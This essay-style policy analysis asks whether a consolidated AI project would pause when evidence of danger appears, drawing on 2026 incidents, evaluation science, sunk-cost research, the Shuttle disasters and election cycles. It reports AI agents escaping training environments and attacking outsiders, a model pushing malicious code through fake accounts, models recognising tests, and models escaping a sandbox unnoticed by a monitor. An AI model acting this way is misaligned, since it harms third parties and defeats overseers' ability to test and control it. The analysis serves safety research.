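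Engineers could also fix the problem by sealing off the training environment, then test whether agents could still get out. A project that suspected its best model of hiding its aims, or that was about to automate AI research, might have no comparable fix. It might need to wait months or years, and no developer paused for anything close to that long in 2026. OpenAI's two-week pause was about a thirteenth as long as the six-month halt in the earlier cost estimates.

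There is some evidence that competition matters more for bigger pauses. In September, Altman talked to OpenAI's staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, although Siddiqui reported that agreement might be difficult. OpenAI had just shown that it could manage a short, partial halt alone. Altman's interest in a joint pause suggests he thought OpenAI would lose too much ground to rivals if it went further alone. That supports the case for consolidation better than the halts do.

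Both of OpenAI's broad halts came after models had escaped their limits. Fortune reported that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had been working together for months, apparently without the company's knowledge. Training continued throughout that time. When test results alone suggested that Astra was dangerous, OpenAI suspended only the work that did not meet its new controls. The comparison is rough, because the Astra results arrived within weeks of the attack, when the company was already on alert. But it suggests that developers halt more of their work after an incident than after a worrying test result. A project that waits for an incident before pausing may be unable to recover from the first serious one.

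A consolidated project might also face less pressure to stop after an incident. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and was free to discuss it. Journalists, legislators and competing companies could criticise OpenAI because they had no part in running it. A government project could classify an incident, and the officials who investigated it might report to the same minister as the people who caused it. A project without rivals would have less to lose by pausing, but secrecy could also make it easier to continue, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

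In an American national project, the decision to pause would also depend heavily on the president. In the week of the September halt, Donald Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". His stated reason was to stay ahead of China, which would not apply without a rival. But Condon also reported that Trump considers fears about AI overblown. A leader with that view would estimate Δp, the reduction in risk from a pause, at close to zero, and would see little reason to stop even if China had no AI programme.

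## Why evidence of danger may stay ambiguous until late

Even a board that takes the danger seriously could estimate a low Δp, or fail to agree on an estimate, because evidence about dangerous models is hard to interpret. Most of the reasons it is hard to interpret would remain in a project without rivals.

### What a clean test result proves

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially dangerous things such as breaking into computer systems. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure shows only that it did not succeed that time, with those tools and instructions. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that tests of behaviour put a lower bound on capability but no upper bound unless the model cooperates, because a capable model can act exactly like an incapable one. Concluding from such tests alone that a model lacks an ability therefore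 requires assuming that it isn't hiding that ability.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that an agent may also fail for more ordinary reasons, such as getting stuck on a CAPTCHA or a broken server. Finding the most a model can do takes expensive manual work. Test scores can also be too high. If a task is precise enough to serve as a benchmark, developers can train on tasks like it, so models may do worse on messier real work. A board that sees a middling score may not know whether it is too high or too low.

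Tests can miss rare harmful behaviour if they include too few runs. If a model does something harmful in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n runs is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Ruling out a rate of p with 95% confidence therefore takes about 3/p runs without harm, which is 300 runs for a rate of 1 in 100 and 30,000 runs for a rate of 1 in 10,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) finds testing adequate for rates of around 1 in 100 and inadequate for rates of around 1 in 10,000. At the lower rate, a model that did a million jobs a day would cause harm about 100 times a day.

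In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 runs. At that rate, the testers were almost certain to see at least one such run. If the true rate had been one in 100, they would have had a 65% chance of seeing none in 43 runs.

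Developers can also miss evidence of danger that is already in their records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that turned up the three break-ins the company reported in July. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth case among them. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released by early March. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but the evidence of the fourth case had been in Anthropic's files for about seven months before staff found it.

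### Hard tests run out

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

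The same report warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure. A test can't distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one once both solve nearly every task in it. This had already happened to METR's earlier set of tasks by March, when Ajeya Cotra, who works there, wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra (2026) estimates Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current doubling rate, that range spans 13 months of progress.

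Harder tests are slow and expensive to build. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over $1 million. Testers often guess how long tasks take people instead. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

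Because of these gaps, a board can be unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold even when it is fairly sure how fast capability is growing. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than four months of progress at the current pace.

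It is also unclear how well performance on these tasks predicts performance on other work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's update included tasks that depend on judgement, and that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. These results give good reason to doubt that a model with a 27-hour horizon can replace a researcher for 27 hours. They are less reassuring about hacking, because a model can easily check whether a hack has succeeded.

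Better access doesn't always resolve the ambiguity. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR as concluding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. A board might be unconcerned by the low end of that range and alarmed by the high end. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain.

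Consolidation might reduce this ambiguity a little. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. A project without rivals would not have that reason for secrecy, though it would still want to protect its methods from theft.

### Models that recognise a test

Many models can tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each family of closed models, the newest did best.

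Later models seem to think constantly about whether they are being evaluated. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), UK AISI warned that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Considering the possibility is different from concluding that it is being evaluated. If the model also considers this in 96% of ordinary jobs, doing so doesn't help it distinguish those jobs from tests.

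The most important question for a pause is whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes what it does. Anthropic has some evidence from tools that read a model's internal state. In 43% of audit transcripts, the readings linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or of whether it makes the model behave better or worse.

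A model that suspects it is being tested could behave better or worse as a result. A model that wants to pass will behave well. Mythos 5 did the opposite in July, when it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They therefore recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it believes nothing is real.

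XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and UK AISI, which both investigated, disagreed about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being tested. If training was the cause, the danger has shrunk, but if the models were reacting to the test, it may only have become harder to see. A consolidated project's safety team and auditors would face the same dispute.

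Reading a model's written reasoning has been one way to reduce this ambiguity, but it is becoming less reliable. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve competition mathematics problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. UK AISI also tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox without being noticed by a monitor that saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected version, Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it tried, it escaped unnoticed 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, and UK AISI considers monitoring useful. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties monitoring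 depends on are weakening faster than they had expected.

### Quiet years and near misses

Insurers estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but no AI catastrophe has happened, so boards would have to rely on informed judgement with no track record behind it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites a 2023 survey of such judgements. In it, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

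A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence of safety. If the risk were 2% a year, there would still be a 90% chance of five years without one. Someone who initially thought a 2% yearly risk and no risk were equally likely should, after five such years, lower the probability of the 2% risk only from 50% to 47%. Those years also involved weaker models than the one the board is deciding about.

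People can draw opposite conclusions even from near misses, which ought to be more informative. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) calls the Mythos 5 case serious although it caused no real-world harm. An optimist on the board could point out that the testers found the problem, told the public and fixed their systems. A pessimist could reply that UK AISI added real-time monitoring only afterwards, and that the world was lucky the model was no more capable. Amodei makes the pessimist's argument about the attack on Hugging Face. He says the attack is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt, but that a swarm of agents with the same aims and greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6–12 months such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

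The pessimist has the better argument here. An attack that does little damage is good evidence that the model was willing to attack, and the damage was small mostly because of the model's limited capabilities at the time. The safeguards deserve credit only if they stopped something the model could otherwise have done.

Near misses can also interrupt evidence gathering. After the July incident, UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced only on 1 October that AISI could resume most testing. The pause was probably the right decision, but it meant fewer tests of dangerous hacking ability for about two months after an alarming result.

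### One result and a divided board

These problems could affect a project's decisions. In a made-up example, the project's board thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous. It has a test that flags 80% of dangerous models, but also 30% of safe ones.

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe. The test would flag 80 of the dangerous ones and 270 of the safe ones. So if the test flags a model, the chance that it is dangerous is 80 out of 350, or 23%. Of the 650 models it did not flag, 20 would be dangerous, or 3%.

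Now suppose dangerous models often recognise the test and behave well, which halves the detection rate to 40%. The test would then flag only 40 of the dangerous models, along with the same 270 safe ones.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Test catches 80% | Test catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 10% | 10% |
| After a flag | 23% | 13% |
| After a clean result | 3% | 9% |

If the test flags the model, one board member can say the probability of danger has more than doubled, to almost one in four. Another can say the model is probably safe, since 77% of flags are false alarms. Both claims are correct if the first column applies. A third member may think the second column applies and that the flag has barely changed the probability of danger.

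The third member's view could decide the outcome. In the earlier pause condition, suppose a catastrophe is a loss of 100 units and B and K total 0.7 units. Suppose also that a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and that a six-month pause would halve that chance. If the test catches 80% of dangerous models, a warning means a 23% chance of danger, so a pause is worth 1.1 units and the board should pause. If the test catches only 40%, the chance of danger is 13%, so a pause is worth about 0.65 units and the board should continue. A member who distrusts the test therefore has less reason to act on its warning.

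After a clean result, people who trust the test would lower their estimate of the danger by more than two thirds, while people who don't would hardly change theirs. On these figures, the board should continue in both cases. But if the rules required the project to show that a model was safe before continuing, the clean result would satisfy only those who trust the test.

It is hard to tell which column is right, because measuring the detection rate would require a collection of models that the project knew to be dangerous. Developers can train models to misbehave as stand-ins, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with deliberately adversarial training as part of the case that Anthropic's models are safe. But a model that came to hide its aims without anyone intending it might behave differently from these stand-ins. The report lists as limitations that hidden capabilities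 may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than Anthropic believes.

Members may also have different starting estimates of the risk. After the same flag from the more reliable test, someone who began at 1% would reach less than 3%, while someone who began at 40% would reach 64%. Without a base rate, neither could prove that the other's starting estimate was wrong.

More tests would help if their errors were independent. Three flags in a row from the better test would then raise the board's estimate from 10% to above 50%, while the weaker test would need eight. But a model that recognises one test may recognise the next, so eight flags or eight clean results could be much weaker evidence than they seem.

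Testing and deliberation also take time. At the pace that Kinniment and colleagues report, the time horizon grows by almost 80% between quarterly meetings and tenfold in a year. If a year-long inquiry began when models had a time horizon of 27 hours, the newest models at its end could do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks. The board could stop training during the inquiry, but it would then be pausing before it had the evidence.

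### Whether to stop before the evidence is clear

Scher and colleagues argue that governments should limit AI training before the evidence of danger is clear. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous capabilities, so the limit needs a wide margin. It also has to apply before a dangerous model is trained, because afterward governments would have to control how people run that model as well as how they train new ones. A model that could automate AI research might also find more efficient algorithms, which would make limits on hardware less effective. Waiting would also let more chips spread. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide ban on training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, possibly for decades. They think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the ban.

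The concern about chips spreading is weaker for a global project that already controls them. The other reasons apply just as well without rivals. Scher and colleagues want the ban to come first, and suggest the creation of a cautious, globally monitored AI project as one possible condition for lifting it.

The opposing view is that stopping early would be speculative and would keep researchers from gathering the evidence that would make a later stop useful. Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense for this reason. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Amodei thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what can go wrong.

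Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress take a middle position in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They aren't sure that the benefits of even slowing down would outweigh the harms, partly because governments might do it badly. They recommend preparations that would be useful either way, including thresholds set in advance that would trigger a shift of resources away from the riskiest research. The case for stopping early also has a logical gap. Poor tests create uncertainty, but they "do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists" (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity*, 2026). Someone could cite that uncertainty against any model, including one that turned out to be harmless.

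The incidents of 2026 support the case for having waited until then. Developers learned, without anyone getting hurt, that their agents would attack outsiders and that sealed environments leaked. Under a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, they could not have trained GPT-4, let alone the models involved in these incidents. OpenAI also responded to the evidence with training halts.

The same incidents suggest that waiting for clear evidence next time would be risky. OpenAI's agents had worked together for months, apparently without the company's knowledge, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the January case. At the current doubling rate, models' time horizons on software tasks grow almost fourfold in seven months. If a project had a similar delay and wanted to stop at a given time horizon, it would have to act on signs from models with about a quarter of that horizon, and earlier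 still if its board needed time to argue. This estimate is rough because these time horizons are an imperfect measure of danger.

A project also cannot assume that stronger models will give better evidence. They are more relevant to the danger than the models of 2023, but they are also better at recognising tests and need to write down less of their reasoning. Amodei's argument, which was strong when models were too weak to teach researchers much, is weaker now that they are capable enough to study and increasingly difficult to monitor. A board that refuses to pause until its members agree that a model is dangerous will probably pause too late, though none of this shows that a halt should last for decades or that 10<sup>24</sup> operations is the right place to stop.

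## Sunk costs, schedules and momentum inside a large programme

By the time a project has clear evidence of danger, it may have spent hundreds of billions of dollars and promised results to the governments that paid. Money that the project cannot recover is a sunk cost, and it should not affect the decision to pause because it is gone either way. But people often let it influence them. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, define the sunk-cost effect as "a greater tendency to continue an endeavor" after investing money, effort or time in it. Escalation of commitment is the related tendency to put more into a failing course of action, especially one that the decision-maker chose.

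### The founding experiments and their replications

Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running a company that wanted to build a plane invisible to radar, just after a competitor had started selling a better one. When the project was 90% complete, 41 of 48 students chose to spend the last 10% of the research money on it. When the project had not started, only 10 of 60 chose to spend the company's $1 million on it. In a follow-up, students who read that the project was nearly finished put the plane's chance of financial success at 41% on average, compared with 34% among the other students. Sunk costs might therefore make a board more optimistic as well as more reluctant to stop, though the experiment did not test whether they lower people's estimates of danger.

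In another of their experiments, a university theatre sold season tickets at the full price of $15 or at a randomly assigned discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 for the two discount groups, although nobody had to pay more to attend. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the groups did not differ significantly in the second half of the season.

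Barry Staw, an organisational psychologist, published the best-known experiment on escalation in 1976. Business students played an executive who had to give $10 million for research to one of a company's two divisions. They then learned how that division had done over the next five years and split another $20 million between the two. Students who had made the first choice themselves gave the division they had chosen 64.8% of the new money if it had done badly, but only 46.0% if it had done well, according to *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993).

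Later researchers have had trouble reproducing this. Armstrong and colleagues ran seven comparisons about advertising and product design with 365 people and found little sign of escalation. They point out that Staw's students had too little information to know which division was the better investment, so backing the struggling one may not have been a mistake. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) put Staw's scenario to another 365 people, who invested more in the more promising division. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw.

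The sunk-cost effect has held up better, and most published experiments find it. But it may be weaker when people have something to lose. *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2020) found the usual effect in hypothetical scenarios but the reverse in a task with real payoffs, where people who had invested more at the start were less likely to continue.

The evidence most relevant to a large organisation probably comes from company takeovers. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel 2025) studied mergers in which the buyer had agreed to pay with a fixed number of shares, so stock market swings before completion changed the final price by chance. Buyers who ended up paying more (a price shock at the 75th percentile instead of the 25th) sold off the acquired business 8–9% less often. The effect was concentrated in years when the chief executive who had made the purchase was still in office.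 So sunk-cost bias is real but fairly small, and a project might be easier to stop under someone who did not start it.

AI systems would probably write much of the analysis that a project's board reads, and they may be less prone to the sunk-cost error. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found no sunk-cost effect in one open-weight model in any condition it tested. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave versions of Staw's task to o4-mini, an OpenAI model. When it decided alone, it moved money away from failing divisions. But when two copies deliberated as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one had the final say. Both models are much weaker than those a frontier project would use, but a board should not assume that a committee of AI advisers will avoid the error as well as a single adviser would.

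### Money already spent and money a pause would cost

The value that idle chips would lose during a halt does bear on the decision, unlike the total that the project has already spent.

Suppose one project has spent $200 billion, mostly on past training runs and chips that are now old. Its remaining equipment would lose $2 billion in value during a six-month pause. A second project has spent only $50 billion, but nearly all of it on new chips, which would lose $5 billion in value during the same pause. Both projects' leaders think the pause is worth $4 billion, and it has no other costs. The first project should pause and the second should continue. Someone who reasoned from past spending would conclude the opposite, because the first project has spent four times as much.

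In the pause condition, the chips' loss of value is part of K, the disruption from stopping. Money already spent should not count in the inequality, but it can enter through embarrassment. A minister who has defended $200 billion of spending to the legislature would suffer personally for halting the work. Armstrong and colleagues note that persisting can be irrational for a firm but rational for a manager who wants to keep a failure off the record. An organisation can therefore behave as if it had made the sunk-cost error even when nobody in it has.

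### How momentum builds

In November 1981, the US Congress was reviewing funds for the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal through Mississippi and Alabama. Senator Jeremiah Denton of Alabama said that ending a project that had already cost $1.1 billion would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Senator Jim Sasser of Tennessee, which would gain a shorter route to the sea, made much the same argument that day. Arkes and Blumer, who quote both men, accept that the senators may have had other motives. The obvious ones are jobs and trade in their home states. Congress kept paying, and the waterway opened in 1985.

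A project that spreads its spending across regions gains defenders in each. A consolidated AI project would buy chips, electricity and construction work in many places, and an allied one would buy them in several countries. Some managers count on this support. Arkes and Blumer also quote a nuclear industry executive who planned to start building new plants before opponents noticed, so that by the time they challenged the licences there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". The executive was too confident, because US utilities later abandoned several half-built reactors that had cost billions.

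Funders also want dates. Once managers have promised a legislature a milestone, any delay puts the next budget at risk, and legislators may struggle to tell whether a delay is due to safety or incompetence. Staff and contractors whose jobs depend on the next training run have reason to interpret its test results optimistically.

Organisations may also reward managers for continuing when they should stop. In four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that people rated decision-makers who persisted after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who stopped. Without an earlier investment, the pattern reversed. If officials judge managers the same way, they will tend to promote those who persist.

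Worried staff may leave, which lowers the average estimate of risk among those who remain. Suppose seven members of a ten-person team put the risk from the next model at 1% and the other three put it at 20%, for an average of 6.7%. If two of the worried members resign, the average falls to 3.4%, although nobody has learned anything new about the model. In today's industry, people who leave can start or join a competitor, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI. A consolidated project would be the only employer at the frontier, so more of its dissenters might stay, but they would also have more reason to keep quiet.

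None of this has an easy remedy. Arkes and Blumer found that students who had taken economics courses were as prone to the sunk-cost effect as those who had not. Holding managers accountable for their decisions seems promising, but FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a database of replications, records a failed attempt to reproduce an earlier finding about accountability, even though the researchers increased the pressure in a second experiment.

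### The Space Shuttle's two losses

NASA's Space Shuttle programme shows how these pressures work without a domestic rival. From 1981 to 2011, the Shuttle was the only American vehicle that could carry people into orbit. Its managers twice kept flying with a defect they knew about, and each time a crew of seven died.

According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, one early plan for the Shuttle called for a mission every week. In 1985 NASA was still projecting 24 flights a year by 1990, although the nine it flew in 1985 had already strained the system.

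A defect in the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets caused the first loss. After a flight in April 1985, engineers found erosion on a backup seal, which meant the main seal had failed. NASA responded with a formal constraint on later launches. AmericaSpace's *Missed Warnings* (2018) recounts from the commission's report that the managers responsible "regularly waived" it. The people whose work the constraint would have stopped could set it aside, as with OpenAI's danger thresholds.

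On a call on the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised against launching Challenger the next morning because cold weather would stiffen the boosters' seals. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch. The Rogers Commission later found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call.

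The sociologist Diane Vaughan later argued that the managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Engineers had seen eroded seals on several flights, analysed them and judged the risk acceptable. Each safe return then made a little more erosion seem normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People stop treating an odd result as a warning because they compare it with the last odd result instead of the original design, which in this case allowed no erosion. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, describes a second part of Vaughan's account, "structural secrecy", in which poor communication between layers of administration makes the problem worse.

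Something similar happened with the foam that insulated the Shuttle's fuel tank. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that foam had come off on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images. Staff first saw this as a serious threat but over the years came to treat it as a routine maintenance problem. In October 2002, a large piece broke off and gouged a booster. Managers declined to classify this as an in-flight anomaly, a classification that would have obliged NASA to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. They ordered a study instead, then let its deadline slip until after two more missions.

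NASA justified continuing Shuttle flights partly on the grounds that foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights. This was weak evidence of safety, because if foam had a one-in-38 chance of causing a disaster on each flight, there would have been a 5% chance of no disaster in 112 flights. A few years without an AI disaster would also be weak evidence of safety.

The board concluded that the need to keep to the schedule also appears to have influenced NASA's decision to keep flying after the October foam loss. After large cost overruns on the International Space Station, the White House and Congress had in effect put the station programme on probation, and NASA had promised to launch a station module called Node 2 in February 2004. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. If the next flight had slipped past early December 2002, the station's crew would have exceeded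 their 180-day limit in orbit and NASA would have missed the Node 2 date. Columbia launched in January 2003, foam struck its wing, and the shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February.

The launch date for Node 2 mattered because NASA had promised it to the people who controlled its budget. No competitor was racing NASA to launch it, and Russia, its old rival, was a partner in the station. Columbia is therefore good evidence that internal pressure alone can keep a dangerous programme going. Challenger is a less clear case, because in 1986 NASA was competing with Europe's Ariane rocket for satellite customers and the Cold War had not ended.

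The Columbia report is not fully independent support for Vaughan's theory, since Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents. NASA could also stop flights, as it did from June to October 2002 after inspectors found small cracks in metal liners inside the fuel lines. But this fits Vaughan's account quite well, because the cracks were new and foam loss was familiar. An AI project whose models had been probing the limits of their test environments for years might similarly stop for a new kind of failure while tolerating a familiar one that was getting worse.

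NASA flew no Shuttle for 32 months after the Challenger accident and for nearly 30 months after the Columbia accident. It resumed flights in September 1988 with redesigned booster joints. The United States still had no other way to launch astronauts, and satellites built for the Shuttle were waiting. After Columbia, NASA changed the tank and added new ways to inspect the Shuttle in orbit. It resumed flights in July 2005, largely because it needed the Shuttle to carry the remaining large parts of the half-built space station. On that flight, a large piece of foam came off again. It missed the Shuttle, but NASA waited almost another year before the next launch.

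A state programme can therefore sustain a much longer halt than any AI developer attempted in 2026, and soon after losing Columbia, NASA grounded the Shuttle even for a near miss. But both long halts began only after a crew died. They ended when engineers could offer repairs and the government still wanted what the Shuttle could deliver.

### Bureaucracy as brake and motor

Some people would reply that a large state project would be too slow to be dangerous. Governments can take months to hire staff, buy equipment and approve plans, and each ministry or member state may be able to say no. Capabilities would then grow more slowly, and researchers would have more time to make the models safe.

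This is a benefit, but it is closer to a slowdown than a pause. Paperwork slows dangerous and harmless work alike, including buying monitoring tools and approving safety experiments. The delay also doesn't grow when warning signs appear.

Whether vetoes favour delay or continuation depends on which of the two needs approval. Suppose five offices review a training run, and each independently has a 50% chance of wanting to stop it. If the run needs approval from all five, there is a 97% chance that at least one will block it. If stopping the run needs all five to agree, the chance of a halt is only 3%, even though the offices have the same doubts. Real offices influence each other, which would narrow the gap.

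Bureaucracy tends to delay new work, such as the first data centre or the next training run, and to protect work already under way. Once started, a run will continue for months unless somebody intervenes, and stopping it may require a meeting that nobody has scheduled. Each official may also assume that someone else has the authority to stop it.

Requiring approval to proceed is not enough if people give it automatically. NASA had to certify every Shuttle flight as ready, so in principle a launch could not happen by default. But on the night before Challenger's last flight, engineers had to prove that a launch would be unsafe. Completed paperwork can also reassure people about a risk that nobody has properly examined. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found that managers had deferred to "layered and cumbersome regulations" over the fundamentals of safety.

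Once a programme has stopped, the same procedures can prolong the halt. NASA needed redesigns, reviews and signatures before the Shuttle could fly again, whereas OpenAI's September halt lasted about six days. Rocket hardware takes longer to fix than network connections, which explains part of the difference, but a consolidated project might still be slower than a company both to pause and to restart. This slowness would be most useful after a warning had already stopped the project, and most dangerous during a run in which the evidence was getting worse.

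## Elections and short political horizons

An elected leader who pauses a frontier project faces the downsides immediately. Chips sit idle, contractors lose work, and the opposition asks what the public is getting for its money. If the pause succeeds, nobody can see the catastrophe it prevented, and critics can say there was never any danger.

Under the pause condition, the timing of an election could change whether the project pauses. In the first worked example, a six-month pause gained 1 unit and lost 0.7 units once the rival was gone, so the project paused. If the catastrophe were equally likely to come at any time in the next five years and the election were one year away, a leader who ignored everything after the vote would count only a fifth of the gain but all of the loss, 0.2 units against 0.7, and would continue. The leader would pause only if they gave harms after the election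 more than five eighths of the weight of harms before it.

### Booms before elections

In 1975 the economist William Nordhaus modelled how a government that cared only about re-election would run an economy. A government can reduce unemployment for a while by letting inflation rise faster than people expect. If it does this just before an election, voters get the jobs first, and most of the inflation and the cuts that bring it down come later. Unemployment and inflation would then move with the electoral calendar, a pattern economists call a political business cycle.

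Dubois (2016), in *Political Business Cycles 40 Years after Nordhaus*, gives a simplified version with two periods, the second ending in an election. It follows from Dubois's equations that the government makes output higher in the second period than in the first by

(1 + ρ)m / (2lγ)

Here m is how much voters dislike inflation, l is how much they dislike output falling short of a target, and γ is how strongly unexpected inflation raises output. The forgetting rate, ρ, measures how much voters' memory of the first period has faded by election day. Forgetful voters make the boom bigger, but it happens even when ρ is zero because the government still ignores its policy's effect on inflation after the election.

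The evidence for such booms is weaker than the idea's fame suggests. Nordhaus looked at unemployment in nine countries from 1947 to 1972. The cycle was clear in Germany, New Zealand and the United States, less clear in France and Sweden, and absent in the other four, according to *The Political Business Cycle 50 Years Later*, a Mises Wire article from a free-market institute. In *Political Cycles in OECD Economies*, Alberto Alesina and Nouriel Roubini later tested the model on three decades of data from 18 rich economies and generally rejected its predictions about output and unemployment.

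Dubois finds much more convincing evidence of cycles in what governments control directly, such as budgets. It is less certain whether these cycles win votes. One study that Dubois cites found that running a deficit before an election did not improve the government's chances, while another linked higher spending in election years to bigger winning margins. The pressure may be strongest on leaders who are already in trouble. *Historical Political Business Cycles in the United States* describes research covering 1905 to 1984 that found no consistent cycle, but found that economic trends shifted before elections when recent results had been bad for the incumbent.

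A leader can directly order or postpone a pause, which makes it more like a budget than like the unemployment rate. The budget studies are therefore more relevant, and they give some reason to expect leaders to put off a pause with significant downsides until after a vote. But none of them covers a decision where delaying could be catastrophic.

### Votes for relief and votes for prevention

Disaster spending is a closer comparison. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares the results of five US presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004, with federal disaster spending in each county over the three years before each vote. It separates relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. It also controls for lasting differences between counties and national swings in each election.

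Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on its vote. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the party's vote share there by about 0.8 percentage points, at a cost of about $27,000 per extra vote. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. Federal spending still followed the same pattern as the votes, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

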